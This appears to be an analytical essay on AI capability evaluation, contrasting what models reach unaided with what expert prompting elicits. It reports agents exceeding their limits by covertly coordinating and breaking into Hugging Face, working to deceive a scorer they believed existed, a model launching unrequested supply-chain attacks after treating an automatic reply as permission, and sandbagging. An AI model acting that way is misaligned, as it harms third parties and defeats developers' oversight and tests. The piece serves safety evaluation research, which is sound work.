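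Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. From the pooled results of all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These results make a modest benefit quite likely and a very large one unlikely.

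One explanation Hong and colleagues offer is that the participants had trouble eliciting what the models could do. For example, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and in the one task with enough successes to check, people who used the models more did no better. But in the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, which a better prompt might not have prevented. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Adding a third group that used prompts written by an expert would have shown how much of the shortfall was due to poor elicitation.

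The trial supports the view that access to a capable model is not enough for a novice. It is less informative about a determined group with some expertise, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Participants also mostly used models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks.

Another reason not to rely on the novices' difficulties is that the novices had to know what to ask for, while a model that works out the method itself needs only to be told the goal. A capability therefore becomes easier to misuse as models become able to reach it on their own, because the user no longer needs skill in prompting. This supports the argument's conclusion even if models never act against their developers.

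### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's agents, without human help, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know the attack was happening. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

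OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. But roughly 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and the agents given these impossible tasks began looking for other ways to pass.

OpenAI intended every agent to work in isolation. On 8 July, one agent that had judged its task impossible found a way to leave messages on an internal system they all used, and asked for help. About 1,200 agents took part in the exchange, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they could work out the secret string for any task. They believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a string obtained in the wrong way, so they spent most of their later effort trying to deceive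 it, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer.

The attack grew out of this effort. Some agents looked for relevant data on Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login credentials, and the next day it found a weakness in the site. Around 700 agents joined in. They gained deep access to the company's systems but found no general way to fool the scorer in the period that Wijk and colleagues studied.

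People had instructed the agents to hack something and given them enough computing time for days of work. The cyber classifiers were also off for GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. But no person suggested that the agents communicate, chose Hugging Face as a target, or explained how to get in.

Whether this incident shows a self-reached capability depends on how "reliably" is interpreted. A single incident shows what the agents could do without a helper, but not how often they would do it. Even so, a single attack on a real company may be serious enough to matter.

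### Prompts that travel without their authors

A prompt is only text, so a model can use one without the human helper that the argument assumes. Once someone writes a method down, it may end up in a skill file, on a web page or in another agent's message, where a model can read it long after the author has stopped being involved.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face received help of this kind. One agent discovered the weakness in the site, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds more then joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. One agent with a large budget, which called itself a variant of "PHASEONE", sent other agents hundreds of assignments on various projects. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received an assignment traceable to it. Wijk and colleagues think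 agents may have taken such messages for instructions.

They also judge that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. An individual agent may well have needed help with parts of the attack, but nearly all of that help came from copies of the same model. If copies with the same weights count as one model, the attack was mostly a case of a model prompting itself.

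A defender of the argument can reply that a model still has to find the text and recognize that it is useful. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested lost most of the benefit of skill files when they had to search for the files themselves. Developers can also make models less likely to follow instructions that the models come across. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material that a model will read.

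Neither part of the reply fits the Hugging Face case very well. The agents did not have to search far, because the messages were in a place that many of them were already exploring. Resistance to prompt injection protects a model from text that would divert it from its task. The agents on the message board had no reason to resist, because they were looking for help with their tasks. One greeted its discovery with "We've found other agents!"

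### Instructions that help by accident

A person can also supply an eliciting condition by accident. For example, a company might have ordinary reasons to use the four headings from Jo's car wash trials in all its prompts.

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra may contain an example. In a post of 28 September 2026, AISI reported that the model had carried out supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people then use, without being asked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The tests were simulated, and AISI had turned off the classifiers that would normally block this activity.

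According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model proposed the attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts. Such summaries are normal in long tasks, and agents often write their own. This one may have led Astra to conclude that the permitted routes would not work. If so, the testers' summary helped bring out the attack, though they did not suggest it and Astra worked out the rest.

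ExploitGym's instructions may have had a similar effect. They restricted agents to the specified flaw, which in many cases led nowhere. In the LessWrong discussion of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter calls the test a significant cause of the incident in its own right, because it had models hack and then gave many of them tasks they could not complete. Wijk and colleagues also think impossible tasks drive agents to explore widely for ways to cheat.

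Such accidents are more likely when the eliciting condition is less specific. Nobody will type an arbitrary password by chance, but many ordinary prompts contain an instruction to plan carefully or to keep trying after a failure. Even a rare condition comes up often at a large scale. If one ordinary prompt in 100,000 contains it, a service that handles ten million requests a day will receive it about a hundred times daily. Most of those requests will have nothing to do with the harmful task, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

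The argument can still hold despite this objection if it is limited to capabilities that need a specific and unusual prompt. A capability that appears when someone says "be thorough" is prompt-dependent by the definition, but when assessing risk it is safer to treat it as self-reached.

### Many agents searching at once

An agent that brings out a capability once in 10,000 runs is unreliable, but if 20,000 copies try independently, there is about an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. If the copies can communicate, the successful one can then tell the rest.

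Communication helps even more when a task requires several discoveries. Suppose an attack requires three, and an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each. An agent on its own makes all three about once in a billion runs. With 10,000 isolated agents, the chance that any one of them makes all three is about 1 in 100,000. If they share each discovery before they all attempt the next one, the group has an over 99.9% chance of making all three.

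The Hugging Face agents made some of their discoveries more than once. An earlier generation had already used the internal system to exchange messages, but OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased those messages. New agents started on the evening of 7 July, and some were communicating within about 20 hours. One agent set up the main message board about five hours after others had set up a different one, apparently without knowing about it. Two agents also seem to have thought of personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. In a group this large, some agent could make these discoveries even if each one was unlikely to.

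A defender might reply that a search on this scale needs resources a model acting against its developer would not normally have: thousands of copies running at once, a way for them to communicate, and a way to tell which attempts worked. A single copy that escaped to a rented computer would lack the first two. The third also seems to have made a difference in July. An agent learns at once whether a login works, and the attack on Hugging Face advanced quickly. But submitting an answer to the scorer ended an agent's run, so the agent could not find out what had happened. Some agents near the end of their budgets risked their own tasks to collect information for the others, but the group still made much less progress with the scorer than with Hugging Face.

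So the reply is right about what a search requires, but it is reassuring only if the developer controls its own computers. OpenAI provided the thousands of copies itself and believed it had isolated them.

### The next round of training

A capability that needs a prompt today may not need one after the next round of training, as happened with written reasoning. The same could happen with a harmful capability, because training that rewards success tends to strengthen whatever leads to it.

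Training may have contributed to the events of July. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and OpenAI has described such boards in training. One researcher said agents had learned in training to collaborate with each other in certain cases, which could explain why they took orders from one another. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose, so this remains a suggestion. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says persistence "is valuable, but can amplify misalignment".

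This limits how long the argument holds but doesn't refute it. A finding about one version of a model may not carry over to the next. A developer can test each version again, but capabilities can change a great deal between versions only months apart.

A finding from December 2026 shows how much agents can do with little human prompting. AISI had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, whereas GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run. The agents received only the objective. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in any of its earlier simulated networks. A typical run took 42.6 hours and cost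 $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The task was easier because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But none of these conditions gave the agents a method, so finding a way into this network was a self-reached capability of both Astra models.

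We would need to know how Sol performs with an expert's guidance to tell whether training turned a prompt-dependent capability into one the model can reach on its own. AISI did not measure how much its models could help a human attacker, though it expects that a person steering the agent could improve the results. If Sol would have succeeded with such help, training removed the need for a helper; otherwise, training added something new. In either case, Sol's failures stopped being reassuring within months.

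### Ability without inclination

The last objection is that a model that can do harm unaided is still harmless if it has no propensity to do so. On this view, danger depends on propensity, and it makes little difference whether the model can reach a capability without a human prompt. Voudouris and colleagues regard capability and propensity as conceptually independent, so a model could have one without the other.

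The usual reply is that propensities are hard to establish and may change with the situation. AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks illustrate both points. Astra often sent a request for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. After AISI clarified the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, complete attacks on simulated internet targets still occurred occasionally.

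The rates of 29.2% and 6.3% depend on both propensity and ability, because a model has to finish an attack as well as start it. If both models had started an attack in 40% of runs, Astra would have finished 73% of its attacks and Sol only 16%. The models would then be equally inclined to attack, and the difference in rates would come from Astra's greater ability to finish.

Other tests favour Astra. OpenAI says that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a simulation of 54,218 tasks with 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, although Astra searched for credentials more often. Evidently, a model can behave better than another in everyday work but worse in a security test. OpenAI's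 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The models may also have behaved differently in AISI's simulations because they noticed signs that they were in a simulation. AISI regards this as the main limitation of the results. But it had seen similar conduct on the live internet in an earlier evaluation, which ran seven models a total of 122 times. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, and adds that researchers traced all 19 to "a few connected behaviors". The software developer Simon Willison was not surprised, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the classifiers.

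The agents that attacked Hugging Face also showed a propensity, but a different one from what people usually imagine when a model turns against its developer. Many recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but took part because they thought it would help their peers cheat on the test. At least one refused to join in and called the activity malicious. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title as the full investigation, says that the agents were mainly trying to deceive the scorer and seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans. METR has since called for inquiries into the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

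This weakens the first premise of the original argument. A model can act against its developer's wishes while pursuing a goal the developer gave it. It then already has a task description, tools, computing time and perhaps notes on what has failed, all supplied by people who expected it to stay within bounds. These resources may be most of what it needs to find a method for breaking into another company, even though those people would not have given it one.

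## How tests and safety thresholds treat human help

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which name capabilities that could cause severe harm and set levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Some levels describe a model that helps a person, while others describe a model that works on its own. To check whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI looks for the most that a capable adversary could get it to do, which can be far more than it would do without help.

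### What OpenAI's levels require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas. A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
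| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a good mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

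Most of the Critical conditions require the model to work without people. But "without human intervention" restricts only what people do while the model is working, so an expert could still have written its prompt or scaffold beforehand. A model that finds flaws only when its instructions explain how an expert would search for them could meet the first cyber condition, even though its capability is prompt-dependent. The second cyber condition is closer to requiring self-reached capability, because the model receives only a goal and has to work out the method itself.

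OpenAI wants its tests to approximate the full capability that an adversary could extract. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best scaffolds. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers may also fine-tune the model, since an adversary could do the same. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to elicit capabilities. In the earlier notation, the tests estimate the highest P(success | x, h) that any help h could achieve.

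That is the right quantity for misuse, but the framework also covers a misaligned model that causes harm by itself. It accepts "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one argument that such a model is safe, and this argument depends on P(success | x). If a model fails even with an expert's help, the argument has good support, at least while experts can help the model more than it can help itself. If the model succeeds with help, the argument could still be true, but a test with only expert help cannot show whether it is.

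OpenAI's approach leans towards caution. It proposes requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that reaches High or Critical in a tracked area, even if the model got there only with expert help. This is its proposed response to long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

### The first model at the Critical level

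OpenAI first applied the Critical level for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives evidence about GPT-6 Astra from tests that involved different amounts of help. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the flaws are known, the score is weak evidence that Astra could find flaws by itself. OpenAI then built a similar test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which is better evidence of that ability.

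In expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI does not say in the post how much the experts told the model about where or how to look. It says Astra can do such work "without a person guiding each step", which would be true even if a person had chosen the strategy at the start. AISI's tests on a simulated company network, where the agents received only the objective, are clearer evidence of what Astra can do alone.

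OpenAI may soon change the wording of these levels. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical level. The September assessment still used essentially the 2025 conditions.

### Levels that mention prompting

The distinction between capabilities that depend on prompting and those a model reaches on its own is clearest in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet legal requirements, and it also serves as a public summary of OpenAI's safety practices under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It divides the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers.

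A Tier 1 model shows basic awareness of its situation "when elicited" and deceives people only in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios". For instance, it may deliberately do slightly worse on a test when told to. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade several methods of detection, for example by exploiting gaps in monitoring when it has an incentive to. A Tier 3 model works alone for long periods and avoids detection while carrying out detailed plans. The Tier 3 description no longer mentions prompting or incentives.

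The order makes sense, since a model that needs someone to suggest deception is less worrying than one that needs only a motive. However, the tiers also rise with general skill. Tier 1 models fall short of human experts, Tier 2 models roughly match them and Tier 3 models surpass them. A model that has the skill of a leading expert but deceives people only when prompted therefore has no clear place in the tiers. Separate scales for skill and for dependence on prompting would avoid this problem. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

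Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels for misuse, and others for machine-learning research and misalignment. In July, the company's *Frontier Safety* page listed version 3.1, from April 2026, as the latest. When it expanded the framework in the previous version, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that models able to speed up AI research pose risks both from misuse and from their "potential for undirected action". According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 merges the research and misalignment categories.

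It makes sense to consider the two risks together, because a model that can do AI research could also use that skill for purposes nobody gave it. But a test in which skilled researchers direct the model would measure the first risk better than the second. Anyone who reports that a model has reached such a level should therefore also report how much direction it had.

### A test with three arms

To separate what a model reaches alone from what an expert can bring out, a tester could run the same tasks under three conditions:

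1. The model gets the starting input only.
2. The model first writes help for itself, such as a plan or a set of instructions, and a fresh copy attempts the task with that help.
3. The model gets help written by an expert.

SkillsBench already compares these conditions for skill files. Only the first, in which nobody asks the model to prepare, measures self-reached capability. The second helps explain a low score in the first, because it shows whether the model can write something useful when asked.

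For a fair comparison, the expert and the model should develop their help on the same practice tasks, with the same feedback. Neither should see the tasks used for the final scores, or the help may contain answers. The tokens the model uses to write help should count towards its budget, and the tester should report how long the expert took. Ideally, the expert would also write two versions of the help, one with only a method and one that adds facts, because facts may teach the model something it did not know.

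If another model grades the answers, it should ideally come from a different family than the tested model, because models tend to favour their own output, as Carro and colleagues note. This bias could distort the comparison between conditions, since help that the tested model wrote may make its answers look more like its usual style.

The scores below are invented. They show three models that an expert can bring to the same level:

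| Invented model | Starting input only | Help written by the model | Help written by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| B | 16% | 21% | 80% |
| C | 16% | 76% | 80% |

Suppose a safety threshold is 70%. A tester who measured only the last column would report that all three models had crossed it, and for misuse by an expert they present the same risk. Only model A crosses it alone. Model B depends on the expert, so its developer could reasonably argue that it lacks the autonomous capability. Model C also scores 16% alone, but a simple request to prepare raises its score to 76%. Many ordinary prompts contain such a request, so for safety purposes model C is closer to A than to B.

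Small differences in the table would mean little, because with one run on each of 200 tasks, a score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. The number of attempts matters more, because a model that scores 16% on a single attempt may do much better if it can try repeatedly and check its work.

### When the test supplies the condition

The first arm assumes that the starting input contains no hint about how to succeed, but a test can accidentally provide one. ExploitBench tells the model that a flaw exists. Outside a test, an attacker usually doesn't know whether a program has a flaw worth looking for. Knowing that it does can justify hours of searching that a model would otherwise abandon. A folder left over from an earlier run, a tool with a revealing name or a list of failed attempts could also help the model.

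One remedy is to include tasks in which the hint is false. If a tester tells the model that every program has a flaw when half have none, a correct report of a flaw is more informative, and the tester can count the false alarms. Another is to remove one feature of the environment at a time and see whether the score falls. Both take more runs, and impossible tasks can lead agents to look for ways around the test, as happened with OpenAI's agents in July.

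An environment can also be too bare. Astra, for example, scored far lower on ARC-AGI-3 in the scaffold that did not preserve its reasoning. The starting input should therefore match the settings in which people will run the model, including any memory and tools. A tester who is unsure about those settings should test more than one.

### When models write better help than experts

Testing a model with expert help gives a cautious estimate of what it could do alone only as long as the expert's help is better than the model's own. So far it usually has been, but on the SkillsBench task about a shifting web page, Claude passed with the skill file it wrote itself and failed with the one experts wrote. Astra has also written game-playing scaffolds that came close to the one its developer designed.

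Suppose that a future model scores 86% from the starting input, 88% with help it wrote on request and 80% with an expert's instructions. The instructions might lower the score by holding the model to a method that suits people, or by stopping it from using a better one. If the threshold is 85%, a tester who used only the expert's instructions would conclude that the model was below it, even though the model exceeds it without them. The test would also understate the danger from misuse, because a criminal could leave the instructions out.

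The easiest correction is to use the highest of the three scores as the estimate of what someone could bring out of the model. A tester could also add a condition in which the expert and the model write the help together, since a real attacker may well do this. OpenAI's rule to use the best available scaffolds would allow testers to include model-written ones, but testers would first have to ask models to write them.

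A model that deliberately does badly is harder to deal with. It could write poor help for itself and also make poor use of the expert's help, so all three scores would be low. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and lists two possible responses: find a way of eliciting capabilities that overcomes it, or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. This policy is sensible when testers have reason to doubt their elicitation, although it will sometimes restrict a model that is less capable than they fear.

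### Sampling contexts or mapping them

Voudouris and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which also applies to the three-arm test. They argue that elicitation samples behaviour in a tiny fraction of the contexts a system might meet, and that testers choose those contexts because they expect trouble there. They make this argument mainly about tests of propensity. For capabilities, they mainly criticise benchmarks, which average scores over whatever tasks somebody collected.

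Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark to a crude way of measuring the temperature of tea. Someone dips eight things into the cup, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, and records whether the chocolate melts and whether each person flinches. If five of the eight react, the tea scores 62.5%. Hotter tea will tend to score higher, but the score depends on which objects were at hand and doesn't show how any of them relates to heat. Similarly, model B's 80% with expert help depends on the tasks and partly on the expert. Voudouris and colleagues note that when studies measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, the result may reflect the team's skill and motivation more than the model.

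Two tests of Astra show the danger of relying on a small set of contexts. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, and checked whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this kind of attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Yet in AISI's simulations, Astra completed unrequested supply-chain attacks far more often than Sol. The tests measured different behaviour, so the results don't contradict each other, but someone who saw only one would get the wrong idea of which model is more likely to exceed its instructions.

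Voudouris and colleagues propose four steps instead. The tester first specifies the system under test, because a model and a product with filters around it behave differently, just as a glass in a padded box is harder to break. The tester then forms a hypothesis about which features of the context affect the behaviour, and measures those features without looking at how well the system performs. Finally, the tester varies them and estimates

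p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour, π stands for the features of the context and θ for the properties of the system. For arithmetic, π might include the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how often a digit has to be carried. The result is a curve rather than one score, and it could show, for example, the largest number of steps at which the model is still reliable.

The amount of help could be one of these features. Voudouris and colleagues do not propose this, though they mention that the availability of tools and the ambiguity of the prompt may matter. A tester could start with no help, then add a request to plan, the name of a method, a full description of the method and finally the facts it requires, varying the difficulty of the task at each stage. The tester might find that a model needs no help with tasks of up to five steps, needs the name of the method for tasks of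 six to ten steps, and fails at longer tasks even with everything supplied. This would be more useful than just classifying the capability as prompt-dependent or not, because it would show what a helper would have to know.

For tasks too dangerous to test, Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. This requires a good theory of which features make tasks hard for language models, which they acknowledge nobody has yet. It also requires performance to change predictably. A password-locked model goes from weak to strong when a single string appears in its prompt, and a curve fitted to results from ordinary prompts would not predict the jump. An adversarial search might find the string, and one success would prove that the capability exists but would not show how often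 anyone would come across it.
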